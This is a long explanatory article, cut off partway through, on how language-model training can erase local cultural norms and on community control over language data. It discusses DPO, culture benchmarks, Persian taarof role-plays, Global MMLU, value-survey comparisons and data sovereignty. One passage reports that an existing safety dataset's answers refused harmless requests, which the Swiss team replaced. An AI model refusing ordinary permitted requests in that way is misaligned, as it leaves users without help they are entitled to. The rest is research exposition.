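# Cultural and linguistic knowledge in AI alignment, and community control over language data

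## How a language model acquires values, and what culture and data sovereignty mean here

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). That ability alone does not make its answers polite, truthful or safe, so developers train the model further, or instruct it, until its behaviour fits values or rules they choose. This process is called value alignment. Because the developers live in a few countries and the users almost everywhere, researchers have asked whether alignment replaces local norms with those of a dominant group. A local norm is a rule of conduct, speech or judgement that holds in one community but may not hold in another. A separate body of work, much of it led by Indigenous peoples, examines who has authority over the recordings, texts and knowledge from which models learn.

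Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) illustrate the first problem with two questions in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*. "What share of the body is water?" has the same right answer in every language, but the answer to "What is the emergency number?" varies by country. Callers dial 911 in the United States, 112 in Greece and 119 for an ambulance in South Korea. Han and her co-authors call the first kind of knowledge universal and the second culturally adaptive, meaning a shared idea that local norms, contexts or regulations fill in differently. Cultural localisation means giving the answer that fits the user's setting in such cases.

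### Who chooses at each stage of training

The companies with the most capable models publish little about how they train them. Two fully open projects publish their data and training methods: Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, and Apertus, from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. Readers can see who made which decisions in training these models, though commercial practice may differ.

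Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. Millions of people wrote the text without a language model in mind. Engineers decide which sources and languages to keep and how often to repeat them, but they can only choose from what exists in digital form. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that data is easily available for about 1,500 of the world's 7,000 languages. The text used in pretraining probably includes dozens of emergency numbers, some far more often than others.

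Post-training is everything after pretraining, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the model example requests paired with good answers. Increasingly, another model writes those answers. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists 3.7 million text examples, of which 45 per cent are mathematics, reasoning and code, and 2,674 are for Swiss German dialects. For safety, the Swiss team started from an existing dataset but found that its answers refused harmless requests and sometimes complied with dangerous ones. They had an OpenAI model write new answers and a Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, check them. The team chose the requests and the procedure, but the wording of a proper refusal came from models built in the United States and China.

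Preference tuning works from rankings. A rater, human or model, compares several answers to one request, and training moves the model towards the answers that ranked higher. One route goes through a reward model, which learns from many rankings to predict what raters prefer and then scores new answers. For ordinary topics the first Apertus, which *Apertus* (2025) describes, borrowed a ready-made reward model that had learned from 26 million ranked pairs. The other route trains directly on the pairs. In direct preference optimisation, a widely used method of this kind, the quantity to minimise for one pair is

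loss = −log σ( β [ log( p(a|x) / p₀(a|x) ) − log( p(b|x) / p₀(b|x) ) ] )

where x is the request, a the preferred answer and b the rejected one. The model in training gives an answer probability p, and a frozen copy from before this stage gives it p₀. The constant β controls how tightly the frozen copy restrains the change, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Lowering the loss makes a more likely and b less likely, relative to the frozen copy. No term in the formula records who ranked a above b, or where the user lives. If a rater in Ohio marks "911" as the better reply to a question in Greek, training raises the probability of 911 for Greek speakers.

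Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) write in *Multilingual != Multicultural* that companies typically employ American crowd workers as raters. No person ranked answers for Apertus 1.5. Xu and colleagues took about 246,000 prompts from the Olmo project, discarded the original answers and rankings, and collected new answers from 24 models for their larger model. A Qwen model scored each new answer for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. In a further round for the larger model, and in the only round for the smaller one, a Qwen judge scored the model's own new answers on helpfulness alone. The larger model gained 8.7 points on tests of cultural knowledge over this stage, so using an outside judge does not necessarily cause cultural loss.

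Many developers also reward answers that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests. Ettinger and colleagues do this after preference tuning, while Xu and colleagues do it before. A checker with one stored answer is enough for the water question, but it would also need the user's country to check the emergency number.

Some developers also write rules, which a model uses to judge answers. The first Apertus team drafted a charter of eleven articles from Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism and multilingualism. A Qwen model scored answers on controversial topics against the charter from 1 to 9. The team also asked 163 Swiss residents whether they agreed with the charter, and *Apertus* reports average agreement of 97.3 per cent, excluding neutral replies. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because few people would vote against "Preventing Harm" and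 the respondents had no part in writing the charter.

For version 1.5 the judge wrote feedback instead of scores, and the team applied this step only to the smaller model. Xu and colleagues had tried letting the model criticise its own answers. This brought it closer to the Swiss charter, with a win rate of 73.2 per cent against 67.4 for the Qwen judge, but lowered its mathematics performance by roughly 3 per cent, so they chose Qwen to interpret the charter. Written rules also leave much open. An instruction to use verified facts is enough for the water question, but it does not specify whose emergency number the model should give.

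### What researchers mean by culture

Most language-technology research on culture defines the word only vaguely, if at all. The survey *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024) found that the datasets serve as the definition, so culture means whatever a test measures. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, closely examined 20 such tests and sorted them by four views of culture. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, later used the same four views to label training data, and the examples below come from their labelled samples.

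| View of culture | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Facts, traditions and symbols | Why people visit Lumbini for the festival of Baisakh Purnima |
| Preferences | Shared moral, social and political attitudes | A British user's regret over Brexit |
| Norms of interaction ("dynamics") | How people speak and act in a particular setting | How a shy visitor might approach Americans |
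| Bias | Stereotypes attached to a group | Guessing from two women's names which of them avoids drugs |

Unlike the other rows, which describe what people know, value or do, bias is a fault in a model's output. AlKhamissi and colleagues added it specifically for evaluating language technology. The categories are hard to apply. When Sahu and colleagues had three people label the same samples, agreement ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

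Still, the distinctions matter for interpreting test results. A country's emergency number is a piece of knowledge, but norms of interaction govern when to call it and whether an older relative should hear about a quarrel before the police do. A model could give the right number for every country and still give bad advice on these norms. Most of the prominent tests cover knowledge and preferences.

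Because culture is hard to observe directly, researchers use a proxy, usually language or nationality. There is a sensible case for language because, as Rystrøm and colleagues point out, users seldom state their nationality, and the language of the question may be the only clue. But Portugal and Brazil share Portuguese, and their values differ measurably. Han and colleagues had to pick one country per language for their tests and chose Spain for Spanish, which makes "911" a wrong answer in Spanish even though it is Mexico's emergency number. A language can also vary within one country. Romansh, a national language of Switzerland, has six distinct varieties, and the first Apertus model had trouble keeping to the right one.

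Skill in a language does not guarantee knowledge of its culture. *MSQA* (2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions written natively in 11 language groups and found that strong multilingual performance can hide weak cultural knowledge. Rystrøm and colleagues compared models' answers with the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of values and beliefs. Better language skills went with a closer match to local values among Google's Gemma models but not among OpenAI's models. The study covers only four languages, all European in origin, and models that are now old, so it cannot show how language skill and cultural values relate in general, but it does show that better language skills do not always come with a closer match to local values.

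Nationality is a good stand-in for culture on questions such as emergency numbers, which states assign, but it works less well for most other things. AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise one test for putting Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label and another for treating Arabic as "Middle Eastern culture". They argue that colonial history and politics drew many borders and that communities live across them, but they would keep the nation as one layer of description among several. People within a country also disagree: some Danes oppose abortion, though the subject divides Denmark far less than it does the United States. Rystrøm and colleagues therefore treat a culture's values as a distribution of views and ask whether a model reproduces it. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) takes the fair middle position that stand-ins such as prompt language and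 value surveys show part of a culture. *CultureMINE* (2026), another survey paper, adds that language, region, nationality and demographic group capture different things, so results from one do not carry over to another.

Flattening is the loss of real differences between or within cultures in a model's output. A model that tells everyone to dial 911 flattens differences between cultures. Flattening within a group is harder to notice. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) compared four models with human participants from various identity groups and found that the models' answers were less varied on nearly every measure. Across 100 responses, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to use only three of the five options. Fitting a model to a culture can make this worse. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports that as models came closer to a population's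 preferences, their answers drifted towards the majority's. Flattening is also broader than stereotyping. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) defines it as a narrow portrayal of a culture, which becomes a stereotype only when reduced to a set of stereotypical descriptors.

### Three senses of data sovereignty

Community data means recordings, texts and knowledge from an identifiable language or cultural community. People who argue over its control often use the phrase "data sovereignty", but with different meanings. Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Mana Raraunga*, an explanatory report from New Zealand, sets out the main ones.

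Data sovereignty typically means that a country's rules apply to data stored there. The term came into use in the early 2000s, when governments wanted legal power over data that the internet carried through their territory.

**Indigenous data sovereignty** is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data from or about them, whoever holds it. The right depends on where the data came from, and iwi (Māori tribes) and other kinship groups count as nations. It belongs to the group as well as to its members, and ordinary privacy law handles group rights badly. New Zealand's Privacy Act 2020, for example, protects individuals and makes no provision for collectives. Indigenous organisations have turned the idea into working principles, including CARE and OCAP.

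**Data localisation** is only a rule that data must be stored or processed within a given jurisdiction. Russia requires cloud services to keep its citizens' data in Russia, and China has a similar rule for data on foreign companies' Chinese customers.

Storing data in its home country does not guarantee control over it. Royal Society Te Apārangi explains that the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities access data that a US-owned company stores in New Zealand. State control also does not guarantee Indigenous control. If New Zealand moved every record about Māori back from foreign servers, government officials, rather than Māori, might still decide who could use them. But one move can serve several aims. In 2019 the country's Department of Conservation moved the genome data of the kākāpō, a native parrot, from an Amazon facility in Sydney to New Zealand. This changed where the data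 was stored, but it also bears on Māori claims because Indigenous data includes data about animals and land.

### Two questions

Researchers can largely determine whether alignment can erase local norms by comparing a model's answers before and after a training stage. Who may decide what happens to community data is a question of authority, so researchers can't settle it with test scores.

A developer could scrape a community's recorded stories without asking and train a model that uses the community's forms of address perfectly, and the community would still have a grievance. Consent does not protect a community's norms either, since speakers might license their recordings for pretraining and a judge at a later stage of training might still rank their way of speaking below a more familiar one. A community may also refuse to share its data, in which case the model's ignorance results from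 that decision rather than from a failure of alignment.

The emergency number example doesn't show this difficulty, because governments publish the number and want everyone to know it. But much of the evidence for norms of interaction lies in what particular people wrote or said. Sahu and colleagues found cultural content in 68 per cent of the prompts they labelled in Aya, a fine-tuning dataset that volunteers from many language communities wrote, compared with 12 per cent in Olmo's fine-tuning data. They used a model to label the prompts, and they work at Cohere Labs, which also ran Aya, but the gap is wide. Somebody therefore often has a claim over the data that would most improve cultural accuracy.

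Existing safeguards do not always protect that person. Xu and colleagues honour machine-readable opt-outs by website owners and apply them even to older copies of a site, which is stricter than the law requires in many places. But the site's owner may be a museum or a broadcaster, and the people whose stories it hosts have no equivalent way to opt out.

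## Why translation does not carry cultural norms

Developers who want a model to work in a language with little native text commonly translate English material, which is plentiful. They translate examples for supervised fine-tuning, tests of whether the model refuses dangerous requests, and benchmarks of its capabilities.

*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) describes an Iranian taxi driver who ends a ride by telling the passenger, "Be my guest this time." A passenger in Iran would understand the offer as a courtesy and insist on paying. Suppose an English training example contains the same scene, with "That's very kind, thank you so much!" as the good answer, and a translator puts both lines into fluent Persian. The answer would still be wrong for Iran, because the English writer assumed the driver meant the offer literally. A model trained on the translated pair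 would learn to accept the free ride.

English speakers who write a safety test draw on the slurs and taboos they know, so the Persian translation tests whether a model will repeat an American slur in Persian. It contains no insults that only Persian speakers would recognise, so a model can pass the test and still use one. Similarly, an exam question about American voters is still about American voters after it is translated into Yoruba.

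### Taarof, where a polite answer can be wrong

The driver's offer is an example of taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness, in which people often say something other than what they mean. A host repeats an offer after the guest has refused it. Someone who receives a compliment plays it down while the other person insists. Persian speakers learn taarof through years of practice rather than from instruction, which makes it hard to write down as rules for a model.

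Gohari Sadr and colleagues built a test of 450 role-plays from 15 academic and cultural references. Each role-play specifies a place, a role for the user, a role for the model, some background, the user's opening line and the response expected under Persian custom. The model receives everything except the expected response. In one role-play, the model is an employee in an Iranian office whose boss gets up for coffee and asks, "Do you want some coffee?" The employee should decline at first. Taarof would be out of place in 30 per cent of the role-plays, so a model can't score well by always declining. For example, if the model plays a chief executive and an employee has brought a traditional tea for everyone at a meeting, declining could look disrespectful.

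GPT-4 wrote variations on the original scenes, and five native speakers with backgrounds in linguistics, language technology and social science reviewed them all. GPT-4 also judged whether each answer met the stated expectation, and its judgements matched human labels on 94 per cent of a sample of 50. For comparison, 33 people answered 30 of the role-plays. A third of them were heritage speakers, people with a family connection to Persian who are less immersed in it than native speakers.

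| Who answered | Met the expectation where custom calls for taarof (%) | Met it where taarof is out of place (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| Five models, prompted in English | 34–42 | 76–93 |

The models answered much as polite foreigners do. However, the sample was small, with eleven people per group. The five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a Persian adaptation of Llama) all date from 2024, so newer ones may well do better. Native speakers departed from the expected answer nearly one time in five, so 100 per cent isn't a sensible target.

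A politeness classifier from Intel rated 84.5 per cent of Llama's responses as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 per cent of them met Persian expectations. The usual failures were accepting an offer at once, accepting a compliment and asking for something directly. A developer who checked a Persian assistant with a general politeness score would have missed these failures.

Translation did help in one case. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues put the role-plays into Persian, every model improved, Dorna by 11 points and GPT-4o by 33. DeepSeek V3 went from 36.6 to 68.6 per cent. The Persian versions contained no extra information about taarof, so the models had most likely learned some of the custom from Persian text in pretraining, and the Persian prompts made them more likely to use it. A translated prompt can draw on a norm the model has already learned, but translation can't add a norm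 to training examples whose English originals lack it. Training on more Persian text doesn't guarantee improvement. Dorna, which had extra training on Persian, scored 40.7 per cent with English prompts, slightly below the Llama model it was built from.

GPT-4o gave some correct answers for the wrong reason. Gohari Sadr and colleagues wrote 110 pairs of scenes that differed only in gender, and GPT-4o responded as Persian custom expects in 43.6 per cent of cases when the user was a woman and 30.9 per cent when the user was a man. When a woman offered to pay for dinner, GPT-4o, playing her friend, insisted on paying and explained that custom requires the man to cover the meal. Persian custom does expect a friend to insist, whether the friend is a man or a woman. A grader who checks only whether GPT-4o insisted would count that answer as cultural knowledge.

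A small amount of well-chosen material greatly improved Llama's handling of taarof. The original model scored 37.2 per cent on the held-out scenes that call for the custom. Twelve worked examples in the prompt raised that to 57.6 per cent, supervised fine-tuning to 59.0 and direct preference optimisation to 79.5, close to the native speakers' score. In one scene, the model plays a student whose professor offers the better chair. The original Llama accepted with thanks, while the tuned version insisted that the professor sit first. The training set had only 532 examples. Models wrote the sentences, and people who knew the custom supplied the expectations and removed the bad examples. The result probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because the training and test scenes came from the same collection and the same judge marked them. Still, it suggests that the improvement required knowledge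 of the norm rather than a large volume of Persian.

### An American exam in 42 languages

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that developers have long used to compare models in English and, after machine translation, in other languages. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou et al., 2025) examined how much of the exam depends on knowing a particular place. Its 200 professional and volunteer annotators reviewed 2,850 questions, 50 drawn at random from each subject, and marked whether a correct answer required cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge. A question that required any of these counted as culturally sensitive.

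Twenty-eight per cent of the questions were culturally sensitive. The share was 68 per cent in the humanities, but only 30 of 950 questions in science, technology and mathematics were sensitive. Western cultures accounted for 86.5 per cent of the culture labels, and about three-quarters of those Western labels concerned the United States. North America accounted for 64.5 per cent of the region labels.

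One of the marked questions asks about the opportunity costs of a "Mom & Pop"-owned business. Opportunity cost is the same idea everywhere, and a good translator can substitute the local phrase for a family shop. Another marked question asks which of four statements about voting behaviour in the United States is inaccurate. Translation cannot fix this question, because even a flawless version would test a student in Hanoi on American elections.

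Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models on the full annotated sample, the neutral questions and the sensitive questions. Compared with the full sample, an average of 3.4 models per language changed rank on the neutral questions, by a combined 3.7 places. On the sensitive questions, an average of 5.7 models changed rank, by a combined 7.3 places. In Chinese, 12 of the 14 models changed rank, and the smaller of two Qwen models fell three places.

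A Chinese company's model probably drops in the Chinese-language rankings on "cultural" questions partly because most of those questions are about America. Subject matter is another likely cause. Science and mathematics make up a third of the full sample but only 2.9 per cent of the sensitive questions, so a model that is strong in mathematics loses that advantage on the sensitive set. The change in rankings therefore shows that a ranking depends on the mix of questions, but it does not show which model knows most about any culture outside the West.

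Singh and colleagues released an improved version of the exam in 42 languages, with human translations or corrections for 25 of them. They kept the original English questions, added no new ones about other cultures, and acknowledge that spotting cultural bias is not the same as including more cultures. A developer can use the labels to see how much of a model's score in Yoruba depends on knowledge of the United States, but the exam still can't measure what the model knows about Yoruba speakers.

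### Language skill and the language of the prompt

The gain from Persian prompts suggests that a language carries some of its speakers' culture. Two studies that compare models with the World Values Survey seem to disagree on this.

Rystrøm and colleagues wrote prompts in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese that told a model to imagine surveying, say, ten random people on a topic and to give their replies. They never mentioned a country, so the language was the only hint. Another model labelled each reply as for, against or neither, which gives

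value polarity score = replies for / (replies for + replies against)

If seven imaginary people are in favour, one is against and two are neither, the score is 7/8, or 0.875. A real population's score on the same topic is the share of survey respondents in favour. Cultural fit is the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. It is high when the topics with the most support among the model's imaginary respondents also have the most support in the country.

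The researchers compared weaker and stronger models within three families to see whether models that did better on tests in a language also showed a closer fit.

| Model family | Danish | Dutch | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Closer | Closer | Closer | Closer |
| Olmo | Closer | Closer | No clear link | No clear link |
| OpenAI | No clear link | No clear link | Less close | Less close |

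The models also gave unstable answers. When Rystrøm and colleagues repeated a question, the models' replies varied more than repeated samples of real survey respondents did. A model's consistency predicted its cultural fit more strongly than its language skill did.

All nine models fitted American values better than local ones in English and Portuguese, but only one did in Danish and none did in Dutch. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that having one main home country gives a language some protection against American bias. But in an earlier version of the paper, which used an older model to label the replies and included no Olmo models, they found nearly the reverse, with five of six models leaning American in Dutch and none in Portuguese. Both versions support the broad conclusion that language skill and cultural fit don't reliably rise together, but the pattern by language should carry little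 weight until somebody reproduces it.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, kept the model fixed and changed the language of the prompt. They had eight models answer 144 questions from the survey by giving a percentage for each option, and compared the percentages with those of real respondents in ten countries. For each question they calculated

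score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

and then took the average. N is the number of options, and W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how many steps, to turn it into the other. Suppose there are four options, the model puts everyone on "agree", and everyone in the country chose "strongly agree". The whole distribution has to move one step, so W is 1 and the score is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Even a poor guess earns a fairly high score on this scale, so small differences matter. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt.

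Switching the prompt from English to the language of the country's questionnaire improved the match in over 82 per cent of 240 combinations of model, country and type of prompt. For China the average score rose from 0.812 to 0.837, about as much as when Liu and colleagues told the models, in English, to answer as a Chinese person would. Adding five real examples of Chinese survey results to a Chinese prompt raised the score to 0.877. In one exception, GPT-5's match with Germany slipped from 0.883 to 0.880 when only the prompt's language changed to German.

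Both findings can hold because the two teams made different comparisons. Liu and colleagues compared the same model across prompt languages, whereas Rystrøm and colleagues compared weaker models with stronger ones. Suppose an older model's fit with Denmark is 0.50 when prompted in English and 0.60 when prompted in Danish. Its successor has much better Danish but scores 0.45 and 0.55. Danish prompts raise both models' scores by 0.10, but the newer model still fits Denmark less well in either language.

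Liu and colleagues used only countries where the survey ran in a single language, but Argentina, Chile and Uruguay all used Spanish, so a Spanish prompt couldn't single out any one of them. A model's answers can also shift towards a country's answers and still be far from them, and their starting point can be unexpected. With English prompts, DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States and Chile better than China, although it comes from a Chinese company.

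Results also depend on the method of measurement. Liu and colleagues note that Durmus and colleagues (2023) found no improvement when they translated survey questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish for Anthropic's Claude and measured its next-word probabilities instead of having it state percentages. A model can also match a culture's average answers well but misrepresent how much people agree with one another. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applied an anthropological method for detecting shared beliefs to survey data from ten countries and found that models often produced either too little consensus within a culture or far too much.

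A survey, in any case, measures opinions. Nobody at the World Values Survey asks whether an employee should say yes to the boss's coffee.

### What native speakers add

An English sentence can leave out social information that a native speaker of another language would need to express. "Do you want some coffee?" has one word for "you", while Persian has a familiar *to* and a respectful *shoma*. A translator who receives the line on its own has to guess which to use. A native writer who starts with a scene between a boss and an employee chooses the pronoun to fit their relationship. Korean and Japanese mark similar distinctions in their verb forms.

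Translations tend to lose dialect and mixed speech because clients ask for a language by its standard name. A translator asked for "Hindi" will normally deliver standard Hindi, even though many people in India switch between Hindi and English within a conversation.

A translated list of slurs can miss dangerous coded insults. During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, propagandists called Tutsi *inyenzi*, which means cockroaches. English lists of slurs would not normally include "cockroach," so a filter built from a translated list would let *inyenzi* through. A Rwandan reviewer would know to add the word, and would also know when a sentence is only about pests.

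Taboos need the same local judgement. Gohari Sadr and colleagues mention two earlier Persian datasets that test whether a model can sort behaviour into "Expected", "Normal" or "Taboo" in Iran. Only someone who knows the taboos can write the items, and the setting matters as much as the act. For example, it is polite to refuse the boss's coffee but offensive to refuse the employee's tea.

Judging answers also requires native speakers. In one of the taarof scenes, a host tells a guest who has already declined chocolate, "I won't take no for an answer." By custom, the guest should then accept, but one non-Iranian participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!" If that person ranked answers for preference tuning, they would probably rank the customary reply below a refusal.

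OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test built on this kind of expertise. It has 2,278 questions on ten areas of Indian life, from food to law to religion, in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English that OpenAI added because mixed speech is so common. The 261 contributors include a Kannada dictionary editor, a Tamil poet, a chess grandmaster and a professor who specialises in the temples of Odisha. They wrote the questions in these languages and translated them into English only so that others could check them. For each question, they also wrote an ideal answer and a list of weighted criteria. A model checks which criteria a response meets, and the score is the share of available points it earns.

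The scores at launch in November 2025 were low. The Indian exam-preparation site Adda247 lists 34.9 per cent for GPT-5, 34.3 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 28.5 for Grok 4 and 12.1 for the much older GPT-4 Turbo. Developers have since released several stronger generations, so these figures apply only to the models of late 2025. By contrast, *Hindi Language*, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gives GPT-5 a score of 91 on its Hindi index, where the best model has 94.

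The gap between 91 and 34.9 is partly a product of selection, so it can't all be attributed to culture. OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models had failed, and it notes that this could put its own models at a disadvantage against competitors. Still, IndQA shows that Indian experts could readily write questions about ordinary Indian subjects that the best models of the time got wrong. OpenAI's own professional translation of MMLU was becoming less useful to the company because the top models all had similarly high scores.

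### The case for translation

The amount of work that went into the tests described above is also a reason to use translation. OpenAI needed 261 experts for 2,278 questions, fewer than nine questions per expert, and covered 12 languages of one country. Gohari Sadr and colleagues wrote and checked 450 scenes to cover a single custom. Singh and colleagues used translation to turn one existing exam of about 14,000 questions into nearly 590,000 items in 42 languages, though they could afford human translation or correction for only some of the languages and relied on Google Translate for 16. Nobody will commission expert tests for thousands of languages soon at those rates, so many languages will in practice have either a translated test or none.

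Translation also preserves much of the content. Nearly three-quarters of the questions in the MMLU sample required no cultural knowledge, and almost none of the science and mathematics questions required any. A Swahili speaker who wants help with algebra loses very little if the training examples were translated well from English.

Translation also makes comparison possible. OpenAI warns against using IndQA scores to compare languages, because the questions differ between them. A translated exam has the same questions in every language. The World Values Survey's organisers translate one questionnaire into every language spoken as a first language by at least 15 per cent of a country's population. Without those translations, researchers would have no common measure for showing that models fit some countries better than others.

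It is sensible to translate culturally neutral material and pay native experts to write the rest, whether that is test questions, training examples or rules for the model's conduct. Singh and colleagues recommend something close to this for testing, with separate scores for sensitive and neutral questions. Their labels make the sorting possible, but annotators can only label questions that are already in the exam. In an American exam, they can flag a question about American voters, but they can't label questions about the Persian etiquette of taarof because the exam has none.

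## Where in training local norms are lost

A training set, like an exam, can leave out local norms. If the examples at one stage never involve taarof, that stage doesn't reinforce anything the model learned about it from Persian text in pretraining. To find where norms are lost, some researchers count the cultural content in the data for each stage, and others test a model before and after a stage.

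### Cultural content in the training data

For *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu and colleagues used Command A, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, to label 5.6 million samples from ten datasets by culture, subject, task and place. They used a separate program to identify the language. Seven of the datasets show the main pattern.

| Dataset | Purpose | Text labelled | Cultural (%) | Mathematics and code (%) |
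|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | Whole documents | 65.0 | 0.1 |
| Dolci (Olmo) | Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts | 12.1 | 50.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Preference tuning | Prompts | 17.9 | 8.9 |
| OpenThoughts | Training in reasoning | Prompts | 0.8 | 93.5 |
| ShareLM | Record of real use | Prompts | 23.9 | – |
| PRISM | Preference tuning, with prompts from people in 75 countries | Prompts | 50.3 | – |
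| Aya | Supervised fine-tuning, with prompts from volunteers | Prompts | 68.0 | – |

Mathematics and code account for much of the drop in cultural content after pretraining. About one in a thousand pretraining documents is mainly about mathematics or code, compared with half of the fine-tuning prompts and over nine-tenths of the reasoning prompts. Developers add this material because they want models that reason and program well, but it is rarely specific to any culture, so the cultural share falls as a side effect.

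The mix of subjects explains only part of the drop. If the fine-tuning prompts in each subject had cultural content as often as the pretraining documents in that subject, Dolci's mix of subjects would give a cultural share of about 35 per cent, which is well below 65 per cent but nearly three times the actual figure. In the humanities and arts, for example, 88 per cent of the pretraining documents had cultural content, but only 49 per cent of the fine-tuning prompts did.

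Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the method, because Command A read whole documents from the pretraining data but only the prompts from the later datasets. A long article is more likely to mention a festival or a town than a one-line request is. Sahu and colleagues assume that a cultural prompt will get a cultural answer, which is reasonable, but a prompt without a cultural reference can also need a cultural answer. For example, a request for a birthday message to a grandmother names no culture, but a good reply in Korean needs respectful verb forms.

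Comparing prompts with prompts avoids this problem. Users' own conversations in ShareLM are cultural about twice as often as Olmo's fine-tuning prompts. The true difference may be larger, because the team excluded Dolci's code and tool-use sections before labelling it. Post-training data doesn't have to be short of cultural content. Aya and PRISM, whose organisers asked people from many places to write the prompts, both have high figures.

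Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline in cultural share from stage to stage, but their figures don't support this. The preference data has a higher cultural share than the fine-tuning data, probably because it contains much less mathematics and code. The datasets also come from different projects, so they don't show how any one model's data changed during training. The pretraining sample had 100,000 English documents and 10,000 from each other language, so its languages are far more evenly balanced than those in most models' pretraining text. The figures support a large drop after pretraining and a near absence of culture in reasoning data, but they provide little evidence of how the stages in between rank.

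The labels are rough. Human labellers often disagreed about what counts as cultural, especially in French and Traditional Chinese, and Command A's agreement with their majority ranged from 0.11 in Traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. The human check covered only prompts from Aya. The labelling instructions were also loose in places, so an arithmetic problem about the cost of an Indian wedding in rupees counted as cultural, as did a request to translate a passage from Russian to Korean. Labelling errors could easily reverse the order of 12 and 18 per cent, but they couldn't plausibly produce the gap between 65 and 0.8 per cent.

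The cultural material that remains is mostly about facts, such as foods, holidays and place names, with much less about how people speak and behave. It also covers places unevenly. India is the most common place in the cultural part of CulturaX, but the top 50 include only one African country and one South American country. Of the Arabic samples with a known place, 19 per cent concern Egypt and 6 per cent Morocco. Adding languages brought in more places, but the share of cultural material soon stopped rising. Moroccan customs are therefore already rare in the data before post-training starts.

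### Labelling culture as a repair

Sahu and colleagues tried two fixes on Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). They first translated 50,000 Dolci prompts into 66 languages, which gave about 3.1 million examples. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the finished Tiny Aya model further on the 15 per cent that Command A had labelled as cultural.

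In the other experiment, the team kept every example and added its labels as markers to the prompt and the start of the answer. A prompt about writing to a boss in Korea, for instance, might have markers for "Korea" and for norms of interaction. The team removed the markers from half of the prompts and dropped about half of the remaining markers at random, so that the model would learn to supply them itself. They trained the base version of Tiny Aya on this data and compared it with the same model trained on the same examples without markers.

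| Test | What it measures | Change from extra cultural training (points) | Change from markers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd | Whether behaviour in a story is acceptable in a given country | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| BLEnD | Everyday knowledge about different countries | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| BBQ | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.0 | +6.0 |
| Global MMLU (short version) | Exam subjects | −1.6 | +2.3 |
| MGSM | School mathematics | −5.0 | 0.0 |

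In one NormAd story, Emily brings a box of pastries to a friend's house in Zimbabwe, and the model has to judge whether her behaviour is acceptable there. The markers seem to help with such judgements only when the model answers immediately. The headline gain of 8 points was for prompts in several languages, and the gain with English prompts was 2.8 points. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the markers lowered its score by 3.7 points in English and 3.9 in the multilingual version. Extra cultural training raised NormAd scores in all four settings, but only by 0.2 to 3.4 points, and it clearly lowered mathematics performance.

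Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The gain on BBQ also started from a low score. The marked model scored 47.3, while the ordinary Tiny Aya model, trained on a larger and better-chosen mix of data, scored 67.0.

The fall on BLEnD is easier to understand. A marker labels an example as being about Korea but adds no facts about Korea, and the examples were translations of English prompts. Markers may help a model use cultural knowledge it already has, and they take little effort to add. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier projects did better with material chosen specifically for cultural tuning.

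### How fine-tuning sets a model's stances

A count of training data shows what a model could learn at each stage, but Sahu and colleagues say they do not know how much cultural knowledge from pretraining a model later forgets. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested the models themselves, although they measured opinions on contested topics rather than local norms.

They drew 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty, from the PRISM prompts. At each saved point in training, a model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic, and the averages gave the model's stance. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92 per cent. Two measures describe how a stance changes over a stage:

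drift magnitude = probability of the stance at the end − probability at the start

drift time = steps until the probability is close to its highest or lowest point / total steps in the stage

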